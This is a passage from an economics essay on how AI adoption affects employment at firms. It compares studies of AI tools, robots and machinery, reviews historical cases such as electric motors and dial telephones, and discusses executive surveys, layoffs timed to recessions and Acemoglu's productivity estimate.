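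| Hampole and colleagues | Employs people who put AI in place | Firms that recruit from less AI-intensive firms | 2023 | Exposed jobs lose share, firm growth offsets the loss |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Encourages chatbot use | Workplaces that do not | December 2024 | Hours unchanged, to within 2% |
| Bonin and colleagues | First reports AI use in 2023 | Each firm's own trend, then firms without AI | Late 2025 | 11% below trend, all at firms under 100 staff |
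| Raymond and Dillon | Buys Copilot after a contract review | Firms with later reviews | June 2025 | Technical hiring down 36%, no detectable change in headcount |

The two studies of Copilot disagree most sharply, even though they cover overlapping years. Baird and colleagues matched adopters with firms that looked similar, and found more hiring of engineers. Raymond and Dillon used contract dates and found less. Matching can't remove differences that are missing from the data, such as a company's plans for its software. The coarse measure of hiring probably explains some of the gap too. The contract-date evidence deserves more weight on the effect of Copilot itself.

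But the estimate from contract dates describes only firms that adopted because of a review ("compliers"). It leaves out keen firms that would have bought Copilot in the same month anyway, and firms that declined it. About 19% of firms were compliers, while 62% had adopted by mid-2025. Keen firms may have a long list of software they want to build and may hire engineers to build it. Compliers, whose purchasing departments agreed to the tool at renewal, may see it mainly as a way to get the same software from fewer recruits. Ramp's heavy spenders resemble the keen firms, so heavy use could raise employment at some of them while Copilot lowered hiring at the compliers.

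Survey evidence supports the view that a firm's reason for using AI matters. The European Central Bank (ECB) found that euro area firms that use AI significantly are about 4% more likely to hire, mainly because of firms that use it for research and innovation. Firms that used AI to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026), but only 15% of AI users cited that as a reason. These are correlations, and a firm that sets out to cut labour costs may already be in trouble.

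Firm size doesn't explain the differences as well. Small firms account for the growth in the ECB's survey but for the decline in the Danish central bank's data. The growing firms in Ramp's data are smaller still. A venture-backed software company with 27 staff and an established Danish firm with 60 are both small but otherwise have little in common, and the software company has far more room to win new customers. The results for large firms are more consistent. Their total headcount barely changes with AI adoption in the ECB's or the Danish data, although large Danish adopters did move staff from exposed occupations into others.

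Most of these data come from 2023 and 2024, when firms were buying chatbots and autocomplete. Only the Ramp and central bank studies include data from after mid-2025, when coding agents had begun to spread, and they found opposite results. None of these results is a reliable guide to firms that have delegated whole tasks to agents.

The evidence for slower hiring in the most exposed jobs is stronger than the evidence for any change in total headcount. Using different methods, Raymond and Dillon found the slowdown at large firms, and Bonin and colleagues found it at small ones. Neither found more people leaving. The claim that AI makes firms grow depends mostly on comparisons between firms that chose to adopt AI at different times, which are the comparisons most affected by selection.

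### What data would settle it

Researchers could resolve part of the Danish disagreement without a new survey. Statistics Denmark ran or helped to run both surveys, and some firms are probably in both. Researchers could apply the two definitions of adoption to those firms, with the same trends and end date, to see whether the definitions or the methods produce the difference. They could also add fundraising dates to the Ramp study and compare startups that raised money in the same quarter, only some of which then bought AI.

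A randomized trial across firms would be better. A software company could offer free licences and training to a random half of its small customers, and researchers could follow both halves through payroll records for three years. The difficulty is the number of firms needed. Suppose two-year headcount growth typically varies between small firms by 30 percentage points, and AI changes headcount by 5%. If the offer raises adoption by 20 percentage points, the two halves differ by only 1%, and detecting that reliably takes about 28,000 firms. If the offer raises adoption by 60 points, the difference is 3% and about 3,100 firms are enough. The researchers would therefore need to persuade firms that receive the offer to use the tools, and keep the other half from buying them.

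Researchers also need each firm's sales and prices. Suppose an adopter's headcount rises by 10%. If the firm cut its prices and sold 20% more, its growth fits the view that cheaper output leads to hiring. If its sales stayed flat while investors paid for the new staff, its growth fits none of the four explanations and may end when the funding runs out. Almost none of these studies measures output, the T in the identity L = m × T ÷ a.

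## Do growing adopters take jobs from their competitors?

Even if a study accounts for selection and correctly shows that AI made adopters 10% larger, an industry won't necessarily grow by 10% once every firm adopts. Some adopters may have grown by winning customers from competitors, who then need fewer staff. Economists call this business stealing, although it is ordinary competition.

### Two firms in one market

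Suppose firms A and B each make 1,000 units a year with 100 people. Customers buy 2,000 units in total, whatever the price. Firm A adopts AI and its staff produce 25% more per hour, so it needs 8 people for every 100 units instead of 10. It cuts its price and takes some of B's customers.

| Situation | Staff at A | Staff at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| A adopts and takes 400 units from B | 112 | 60 | 172 |
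| A adopts and takes 111 units from B | 89 | 89 | 178 |
| Both adopt and split the market | 80 | 80 | 160 |

If A takes 400 units from B, AI has raised A's headcount by 12%, and a study that compared A with a similar firm in an unrelated market would measure this correctly. But the two firms together have lost 14% of their jobs. A's growth may also be temporary. Once B adopts AI too, A loses its price advantage and each firm needs 80 people, the number a simple forecast from the speedup would have given.

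Researchers often compare adopters with other firms in the same industry, which may be the adopters' competitors. Comparing A with B would then put the effect of AI at 52 percentage points, because the comparison includes B's losses as well as A's gains. If A takes only 111 units, the same comparison shows no effect, although 22 jobs have gone.

B loses 40 people without using AI at all. Nobody could have predicted that from an uplift study of B's own staff.

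The example assumes that lower prices bring in no new customers. If sales rose by 25% after both firms adopted, the firms would need 200 people again. Researchers therefore have to measure competitors as well as adopters to learn what happens to an industry. Economists have done this for factory machinery.

### Robots in French factories

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 of them bought industrial robots, but those firms employed 20% of the workers. Hours worked grew 10.9% more at adopters than at similar firms in the same industry and area, and value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew 20% more.

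To find the effect on competitors, the researchers compared firms that share a main industry but also sell in different markets. Take two firms that mainly make metal parts. One earns a third of its sales from car components, where robot adopters have half the market, and the other earns a third from furniture fittings, where adopters sell nothing. The first firm's exposure to competition from robot users is about 17 percentage points higher (⅓ × ½). Comparing the two removes the effect of anything that affects all makers of metal parts, but a slump in car components would still look like an effect of robots.

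When competitors' robot adoption was 10 percentage points higher, a firm's hours fell by 2.5%. Acemoglu and colleagues then calculated the net effect on employment. Adopters' 10.9% gain in hours is an average that counts every firm equally. The gain is only about 3.5% when larger firms count for more and the estimate accounts for competitors' robots. Adopters had 20% of the workers, so their growth added 0.7% to employment. Competitors' losses subtracted 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%.

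The 2.5% estimate is uncertain enough that the net effect on jobs could be anywhere from about zero to a loss of more than 6%. The loss shrinks to 1.2% if the researchers compare firms within broader industries. When they compared whole industries directly, those with more robots lost more jobs in all four versions of the test, but none of the results was statistically significant at the 5% level. The net estimate also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

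### A more favourable result from the same country

*Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022) also studies French factories, but it covers a longer period (1995–2017) and all kinds of industrial equipment. To deal with selection, it uses changes at the firms' foreign suppliers as an instrument.

French manufacturers tend to buy machines from the same supplier for years. If German machine makers improve, their existing French customers benefit more than firms that buy from Italy. The researchers used other European countries' purchases to infer which suppliers were improving, so the measure doesn't depend on French firms' plans.

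Firms whose suppliers improved bought more machinery and hired more people. A 10% rise in the value of a firm's machinery raised its employment by 3.7%. Its French competitors' employment fell slightly, so business stealing happened here as well. But across whole industries, 10% more machinery raised employment by 9.3%, or by about 5.5% excluding new firms and closures.

Industry employment can rise despite business stealing if firms take some of their new customers from foreign competitors. Aghion and colleagues therefore split industries by how much they compete with imports. Where imports were a large share of consumption, 10% more machinery went with 4% more industry jobs. Where imports were a small share, the figure was 1.7% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Individual firms grew by similar amounts in both groups. Industry employment probably differed because firms in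 the first group took customers partly from foreign factories, while firms in the second took them mostly from each other.

This split rests on a simple comparison over two decades, which is weaker evidence than the supplier method. The split also means that some of the French gain was probably a loss elsewhere. *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) has the same problem. It found that French areas with more investment gained jobs and higher wages, but an area can gain by taking work from a neighboring one.

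### Grants in Finland

*Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) compares small and medium-sized Finnish manufacturers that won EU-funded grants for new machinery between 1994 and 2018 with those that applied and lost. It uses machine learning to estimate each firm's chance of winning from officials' written evaluations, so that winners can be compared with losers whose applications looked about as good.

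Winning a grant raised employment by 23% and revenue by about 30% over the next five years. Revenue per worker didn't change. The average grant was only about €80,000, and the firms already had modern machines, so these results apply to modest upgrades, not a switch to full automation.

In the applications, 74% of firms said they wanted to expand, and only 14% mentioned saving labour or other workforce goals. One piston maker bought a robot and a computer-controlled machine tool because it couldn't make a better type of piston without them. Winners also became more likely to export.

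Hirvonen and colleagues found little evidence that effects on other firms explain their results. Losing applicants grew slightly faster than similar firms that never applied, which suggests that winners did not grow mainly by taking the losers' customers. Winners could still have taken customers from firms outside the study, including foreign ones.

### Workers at Dutch firms

The Dutch evidence is less encouraging for workers. James Bessen, whose cloth industry model was described earlier, and three co-authors had data on automation spending by Dutch firms in all private non-financial industries. Firms tend to automate in bursts, so the researchers could see what happened before and after each burst.

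Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *Firm-Level Automation*, found that firms that automate grow faster than firms that don't, but that their employment growth slows markedly around the time they automate. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore credit automation with faster growth, even though growth slowed when firms automated. Some of the growth at French robot adopters could likewise have causes other than the robots, since the French study had no equivalent of the foreign suppliers or the losing applicants.

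Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) found in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* that automation also made existing employees more likely to leave. Their 2020 draft estimated that the average worker lost a total of 10% of one year's earnings over five years. The losses were larger at smaller firms and among older workers. In *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023) reported that the losses built up more gradually than after a mass layoff and affected far fewer people.

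None of these Dutch results is an estimate of what automating firms did to their competitors.

### Why the studies disagree

The two French studies agree that firms that invest grow, their domestic competitors shrink, and a smaller share of value added goes to wages. They disagree about the effect on total employment.

The type of technology may be part of the reason. Robots do work that people used to do, while other new equipment may just let a factory make more. Robots also account for less than 0.3% of equipment spending, according to a study that Aghion and colleagues cite. But Aghion and colleagues found that even firms that bought imported robots hired more people, so the type of machine doesn't explain everything.

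Exposure to trade explains why an industry can gain jobs in one country and lose them in another. American manufacturers sell more to their home market, so a robot adopter there is more likely to take sales from another American firm. Trade exposure is a poor explanation for why two studies of France disagree, and their different periods and methods probably matter more. The study of foreign suppliers establishes cause more reliably, but it covers only firms that import machinery. Together, the two studies are good evidence that adopters take business from competitors, but weak evidence about the overall effect on French manufacturing jobs.

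What firms use the technology for also matters. A firm that cuts costs on an existing product grows by underselling its competitors. French robot adopters that exported seem to have lowered their prices by 1–6%. The Finnish firms mostly wanted to sell something new or better, and their prices rose by about 30%, although the price data are noisy. The Finnish firms that mentioned only labour saving seem to have added fewer jobs, but there were too few of them to be sure.

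New products can also take customers from other firms, as when a better piston replaces a competitor's older one. But a new product is more likely to add to total demand than a cheaper version of something people already have enough of.

### From factories to offices

These studies are a better guide to which effects to look for than to how large those effects will be. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022) warned in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, an earlier version of the Finnish study, that the results don't directly apply to digitization or to new technology in offices.

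Small French manufacturers rarely bought robots, and 99% of manufacturers of all sizes bought none in five years, so the adopters could keep their cost advantage for a long time. Almost any firm, by contrast, can afford an AI subscription. If competitors adopt within months of each other, none can undersell the others for long, and the industry soon reaches the situation in the last row of the table. Business stealing would then matter less, and headcount would depend mainly on how much more customers buy at the lower price.

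Much office work also has little effect on what a firm charges. Suppose human resources is 2% of an insurer's costs and AI cuts that cost by 10%. The insurer can lower its prices by 0.2%, which won't take many customers from its competitors, though the department could still lose jobs. A software company is more like the French factories, because engineers are a large part of its costs and it sells to customers in other countries. It could grow partly by taking customers from foreign competitors, in which case a national study would record a gain that doesn't exist worldwide.

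Firms' reasons for using AI seem to matter, as their reasons for using machinery did, judging by the European Central Bank's survey on AI use. Babina and colleagues (2024), cited by Hirvonen and colleagues, found that firms investing in AI grew mainly by developing new products.

In the Dutch study, Bessen and colleagues also looked at computers, a case closer to office work, and found that firms' investments in them did not cause the losses that automation did. That is reassuring about AI that helps people with their work, but less so about agents that complete whole tasks, which are more like the automation in the study than like office computers.

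### What the AI studies leave out

The results from Ramp's customers, Danish workplaces and Copilot buyers come from comparing adopters with other firms. None is an estimate of how many jobs adopters' competitors lost or gained.

Losses at competitors would be very hard to see in data like Ramp's. The 1,664 firms that spent most on AI had 27 employees on average and grew by about 10% relative to the comparison firms, or roughly 4,500 extra jobs. Even if all of those jobs came from competitors with a million employees in total, the competitors would have shrunk by less than 0.5%.

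In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that adoption explains at most about a quarter of the decline in early-career jobs, but this leaves out any jobs that non-adopters lost because adopters took their customers. Their finding that hours changed equally at adopting and non-adopting workplaces doesn't rule out such losses, since Firms A and B also shrank equally when A took 111 units. But it would be a coincidence if the two effects balanced so closely across Denmark, and some of the workplaces in the study, such as schools, hardly compete for customers. A large hidden loss therefore seems unlikely up to 2024.

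Researchers could adapt the French method to AI by checking whether firms shrink when more of their competitors adopt it. They would need data on which firms pay for AI and how much each firm sells in each market. They would also need data on foreign competitors, or they would repeat the French problem of counting jobs that moved between countries as new ones. The results would be most useful for software and other services that firms sell directly to customers.

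## Will AI change firms faster than earlier computing did?

Economists could follow the French and Finnish factories for about five years, but most studies of generative AI follow firms for only a year or two. If AI steadily cuts a firm's staff by 10% over thirty years, the firm will have 0.7% fewer staff after two years, a change none of the studies so far could detect. If the same cut takes three years, the firm will have about 7% fewer staff after two.

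Some forecasters expect AI to take decades to change firms, because electric motors and automatic telephone exchanges took that long. Others expect it to take a few years, because AI needs little new equipment, spreads quickly and improves within months.

### Electric motors in factories

In 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, the economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for patience. He pointed out that the light bulb dates from 1879, yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories (recounted in Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). The share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929 (David and Wright 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*). American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about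 three decades before 1919, and by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

Factories built for steam ran their machines from heavy overhead shafts. Because these buildings still worked, replacing them wasn't worth the cost, and owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Firms could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the rest.

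Conditions outside the factory also affected the timing. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright attribute the surge to these changes happening together. So a forecaster can't assume that AI will take the same forty years that passed between the light bulb and the surge.

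### Dial telephones at AT&T

The history of telephone operators is more relevant to AI, because a machine took over one well-defined task. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in the 1920s they made up over half the staff of AT&T, then America's largest employer. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace how slowly machines replaced them. Almon Strowger invented automatic switching in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, had converted 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and finished in 1978.

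In 1917, AT&T's engineers expected automatic switching to cut the number of operators the company needed by 70–80%. But the number of operators in the American telephone industry rose from about 140,000 in 1920 to nearly 190,000 in 1930, because the network grew faster than automatic switching removed jobs. A forecast of operator jobs based on that estimate would have been wrong about the direction of change for at least a decade, although the jobs did eventually disappear.

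Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Before AT&T could replace them, it needed new handsets, new directories, a new way to bill and a numbering system that worked on a dial. It also had to teach customers to dial, and regulators had to approve any price change.

The savings were also much smaller in small towns. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so an exchange with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion possible connections, while one with 450 has about 100,000. Manual switching became unmanageable in cities but worked well enough in the countryside, so AT&T waited to automate rural exchanges until the equipment improved or the exchange grew.

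AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had been testing automatic switching since the early 1900s. The cost of machinery therefore explains only part of its delay in adopting automatic switching. A firm that subscribes to an AI service avoids buying equipment, but it still has to redesign the work that depends on the automated task.

The slow national average also hid abrupt local changes, because each exchange switched to dial on a single date and then needed far fewer operators. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that ten years later, the operators who had held these jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working. Later cohorts of young women were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, because clerical and service work grew.

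### The case for years, not decades

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He has since also argued that when AI automates 90% of a job, people move to the remaining 10% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

AI is cheap to start using. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 American finance executives in which the median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. Most of the money goes on subscriptions, services and training. Capital deepening, a rise in equipment and other capital per worker, accounts for about 15% of the productivity gain these executives expect from AI, compared with roughly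 half of the gains from computing in the 1990s.

AI has also spread much faster than electric motors did, though the usual comparison exaggerates the difference. About 69% of firms use AI, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). That figure includes firms that use AI only a little, while the figures for motors measure their share of factory power. Executives in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. That is about 4% of a 40-hour week, close to motors' share of factory power in 1900. The executives' staff may use it more, and the survey is almost a year old.

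The technology is also improving faster. Automatic telephone switching matched operators for speed and accuracy only around 1917, 28 years after its invention. AI coding tools went from suggesting lines of code to completing whole tasks in about three years.

The best argument that AI will change firms faster is that it can adapt to how they already work. Dial telephone exchanges needed new handsets and directories, but an AI agent can read the same emails and fill in the same forms as the clerk it replaces. A firm could then automate a task without redesigning everything around it. This helps less where the obstacle is that a person must take responsibility for the result, as with the code reviews that now hold up software.

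AI will probably change some tasks faster than others. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that hybrid seed corn and antibiotics spread quickly because farmers and doctors could use them without changing much else. Answering a standard customer query can similarly be done without changing much else, while changing a bank's core software affects many other people's work. A single forecast of when AI will affect jobs is therefore unlikely to be right for both.

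The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change firms slowly. They call it a "normal technology", and Narayanan expects checking and supervision to take up a growing share of each job. Richard Hanania, a political writer, adds that managers keep people for reasons unrelated to output, such as loyalty or having someone to share the blame. He offers no measurements, but speeding up a task doesn't force a manager to cut anyone, especially while sales are good.

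### What executives report and expect

Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee.

They expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. In terms of the identity L = m × T ÷ a, they expected slightly more than half of the productivity gain to go into extra output and the rest into a smaller staff. The expected gain is much smaller than the 15–30% that most workplace experiments find for single tasks.

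A 0.7% cut is about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. Individual firms could make a cut of that size without dismissing anyone. The large firms in Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot lost about 1.8% of their staff a month, so 0.7% is less than two weeks of departures.

The researchers also surveyed employees, but only in the United States, where employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their forecast deserves more weight, but neither group had seen the models that were released in 2026. Yotzov and colleagues warn that extrapolating from the recent past can produce large errors.

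The American survey by Baslandze and colleagues, from the same winter, had similar short-term results. With responses weighted to represent the economy, executives expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs (confidence interval 260,000 to 740,000). Large firms expected to cut 0.7% of their staff, while small firms expected to grow very slightly.

The two surveys differ on which industries will lose the most jobs. Baslandze and colleagues found most of the expected losses in finance and highly skilled services. In the four-country survey, executives in hotels, restaurants, wholesale and retail were among those expecting the largest cuts, although AI can do relatively few of the tasks in many jobs in those industries. Some of those executives may have been thinking of other technology, such as self-service tills.

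### Why revenue lags behind reported gains

Baslandze and colleagues measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. They asked executives directly how much AI had raised output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the employment change from the revenue change. If AI raised revenue by 0.5% and cut staff by 0.1%, the implied gain in revenue per worker is 0.6%.

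The implied gain averaged 0.6% for 2025, with 1.8% expected for 2026. In the March version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues gave larger figures for the gains executives reported directly, 1.8% for 2025 and 3.0% for 2026. They suggest that revenue is lagging, since the gain reported for 2025 roughly matches the gain implied for 2026. But the 2026 revenue figure was a forecast by the same executives, so the match isn't evidence that any lag is ending.

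Executives may overestimate the gain, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Competition could also permanently keep a real gain from raising revenue. If a firm uses AI to cut its prices by 1% and sells 1% more, it produces more with the same staff, but its revenue barely changes. Data on prices and quantities would help separate these explanations, because quantities should rise while prices fall if the gains are real and competition passes them to customers.

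Company accounts offer a partial check. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used a language model to search the earnings calls of 13,331 listed firms, in which managers discuss results with investors. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had described its own use of AI in two consecutive quarters, and matched each adopter with a similar firm that never did.

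Before ChatGPT, adopters' revenue per employee grew about 1.4 points a year more slowly than that of matched firms, with no significant difference in employment. Since late 2022, adopters' revenue per employee has grown about 1.6 points faster, though this is only borderline significant, while their employment has grown 0.7 points a year more slowly. Rice and Guerrini interpret this as the upswing of a productivity J-curve, with firms beginning to replace labour.

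The change in revenue per employee is better evidence than the slowdown in employment. That slowdown was 0.3 points a year before ChatGPT and 0.7 after, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that it increased. Managers planning cuts may also talk more about AI, because that explanation sounds better to investors than weak demand.

### From clerical to technical jobs

Executives expect a larger change in the kinds of people they employ. Baslandze and colleagues report that executives expect the share of staff in routine clerical work, such as data entry and basic accounting, to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, and the share in skilled technical work, such as engineering and data analysis, to rise.

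The lost clerical jobs are mostly at large firms and the new technical jobs mostly at small ones, so few of the affected clerks could move to a new job with the same employer. These shifts are almost invisible in total employment.

Executives gave the overall mix of staff they expected without separating out AI's effect, and computers had been replacing clerks for decades before ChatGPT. However, firms that invested more in AI expected larger falls in clerical work. When Baslandze and colleagues asked which roles AI would replace or improve, executives mentioned replacement about twice as often as improvement for office and administrative jobs, but mentioned improvement more often for computing jobs.

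### Why jobs may disappear in steps

Even steady improvement in AI could produce long periods with no change in headcount, followed by sudden cuts. While business is good, a firm that needs fewer people can wait for some to leave. In September 2026, US employers hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million, or 1% of payrolls. Lichtenberg reports that new claims for unemployment benefits were at a record low in early November.

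Suppose a firm of 100 people has flat sales, and AI lets it do the same work with 2% fewer hours each year. Managers keep everyone, so the staff have a little more time. After four years, 92 people could do the work. A recession then cuts sales by 5%. The firm has to dismiss people anyway, so it also dismisses those it no longer needed before the recession, and cuts its staff to 88. When sales recover, it hires back to only 92.

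A researcher watching this firm would see no effect of AI for four years, then a 12% fall in employment that the recession seems to explain. Lower sales alone would have cut 5 jobs, and AI accounts for the other 7. Attrition also reduces staff more slowly in a recession, because people are less likely to quit when jobs are scarce. If 12 people normally leave each year but only 6 do in the recession, the firm has to dismiss 6 to reach 88 within the year.

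Goldman Sachs economists David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei wrote in October 2025 that AI's full consequences might not appear until a recession, citing the theory that firms use recessions to lay off workers in their less productive areas. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that their colleague Joseph Briggs tested the idea in October 2026 on decades of American data. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover.

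Briggs also studied 25 occupations that past technology had disrupted. Employment in them fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. At that rate, a recession that raised unemployment by three points would cut employment in these occupations by about an extra 12%. Goldman's research in April, as Fortune reported it, found that recessions also add about three weeks to the time that workers displaced by technology spend unemployed, relative to other displaced workers.

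Briggs now estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, compared with the 6–7% Goldman published in 2025. In its 2027 outlook, published in November, Goldman forecasts 2.4% growth, no recession, and another year of little hiring and few layoffs before AI displaces more people.

Four recessions are a small sample, and each had its own causes. Many routine jobs are in factories, which cut staff in any recession, so some of the drops probably had little to do with technology. A recession caused by higher interest rates might also hit building sites harder than offices, if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right about which jobs depend on rates. Even so, a firm that has put off cuts has more reason to make them when its sales fall, and such delays explain the recent calm better than the idea that AI can't replace anyone.

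### How to tell slow adjustment from no effect

The claim that firms are waiting for a recession, like the claim that they haven't reorganised yet, needs predictions that could turn out wrong. The table lists some, with the earliest date when each would be informative.

| Indicator | If firms are adjusting slowly | If AI has little effect | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied productivity gain in executive surveys | Reaches about 1.8% for 2026, then rises | Stays near 0.6% | Early 2027, and again in 2028 |
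| Productivity growth across industries | Spreads to more industries and countries | Stays in a few American industries or fades | 2028 |
| Clerical share of staff at heavy AI users | Falls faster than at similar firms | Falls at the same rate | End of 2028 |
| Headcount at firms that adopted in 2023 | Gap with similar firms widens each year | Gap stays near zero | 2028 to 2030 |
| Exposed jobs after a recession | Fall further than other jobs and don't recover | Recover like other jobs | About two years after it ends |

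The dates for headcount are based on the five-to-seven-year period in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's work on computers. Total employment in 2028 will be a poor test because the 0.7% cut that executives expect is too small for most studies to detect. The Danish study that found no change in hours, for example, could rule out only effects larger than 2%.

Layoffs that companies blame on AI are not a much better measure. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 since May 2023. That is about 5,000 a month, equal to 0.3% of the layoffs American employers made in September 2026. The count leaves out jobs that firms didn't refill and includes cuts that managers blamed on AI but made for other reasons.

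How widely productivity growth spreads across industries may be the most useful early sign. In the 1920s, it accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of American manufacturing industries, from which David and Wright inferred a general cause. Today's gains are much narrower. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker in information, finance and professional services has grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, compared with 2.2% before. In the rest of the American private economy, growth rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%.

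The information industry produced 35% more in mid-2026 than in late 2022 with 10% fewer people. AI could explain that, but so could software firms cutting the extra staff they hired during the pandemic. The Financial Times found that the rise in productivity hardly appears in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where firms can buy the same tools. If AI is the cause, the gains should reach other countries and industries by about 2028, once firms there have had time to learn to use it.

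The fast view can be tested sooner. Amodei's range of one to five years ends in May 2030. If unemployment is to reach 10% by then, layoffs or a collapse in hiring should be obvious in the monthly figures well before that, without a careful comparison of firms.

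## What a forecast of employment should include

Amodei gave unemployment rates and a date but did not explain how faster tasks would lead to that unemployment. Other forecasters have published the steps in their reasoning, but most model only a few in detail and hold the rest constant, sometimes without saying so. The steps held constant often determine whether firms hire or cut jobs.

### Counting exposed tasks

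The simplest method is to count the exposed tasks in each occupation. A famous early count, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne in 2013, put about 47% of American jobs at "high risk" of automation. Frey has since acknowledged that their timeline was too aggressive, according to Hazan (2026), in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*

An exposure score estimates the share of working time that AI could affect, which is one step in forecasting employment. Anyone who reads it as a forecast of job losses also assumes that every firm adopts AI, that AI does the exposed tasks entirely, and that customers buy no more than before.

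*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that averaging a job's tasks into one score hides bottlenecks. The remaining tasks may matter more than the automated ones. David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argue that a job requires more expertise and pays better when AI automates its simple tasks, and that the reverse happens when it automates the difficult ones.

Exposure to AI has some predictive power. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared exposure with vacancies in the UK Civil Service and found significantly fewer vacancies in more exposed roles from the second year after ChatGPT's release onwards. In the first year the link was weaker and just missed significance (p = 0.057). This fits slow adoption but is only weak evidence of a delay. Government departments mostly don't sell their work, so they gain no customers when it becomes cheaper to produce.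 A software company could, so the same exposure score there could go with more hiring.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, went a step further and estimated how much AI would raise the productivity of the whole American economy over ten years. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

The estimated 0.66% rise in total factor productivity is the product of three numbers. The first is the wage-weighted share of work exposed to AI. The second is the share of that work which firms could profitably give to AI. The third is the average cost saving on each task, which is 14.4% because AI saves 27% of labour cost and labour is a little over half of total cost.

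Hulten's theorem justifies multiplying a task's cost saving by its share of spending. If a task accounts for 1% of spending and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy becomes about 0.1% more productive. Workers and spending will also move between tasks, but in a competitive economy those movements add very little as long as the changes are small.

Acemoglu then lowered the estimate because the experiments covered tasks that AI learns easily. If 73% of exposed tasks are easy and the gains on the rest are a quarter as large, the estimate falls by about a fifth, to 0.53%.

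Some of the inputs are out of date. The 27% is the average from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the early customer-support study, which both tested tools from the GPT-3 generation. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a firm may have to build a system for each task. A subscription to a language model costs far less, so the share of tasks worth automating is probably higher.

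Other economists get very different answers from the same formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the share of work exposed to AI at 60%, the share of that worth automating at half, and the labour cost saving at 40%. Their result is 6.8%, ten times Acemoglu's, according to a comparison in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Three of the four inputs differ substantially. Measured in logarithms, the exposed share explains almost half of the gap, the share worth automating explains a third, and the labour cost saving, which is the only input that uplift studies measure, explains about a sixth.

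The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. Acemoglu does exclude new scientific discoveries and most of the effect of new tasks, because he considers large effects from science unlikely within ten years. AI's progress since 2024 has made that assumption harder to defend.

The larger problem for forecasting employment is that the calculation takes the number of workers as given and assumes that the labour market clears, so everyone has a job by assumption. The size of the productivity gain it predicts therefore doesn't show whether jobs will be lost. In Acemoglu's estimates, AI affects 4.6% of all work (0.20 × 0.23), but a firm that does mostly that kind of work could still lose many of its staff.

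### Forecasts from 2026

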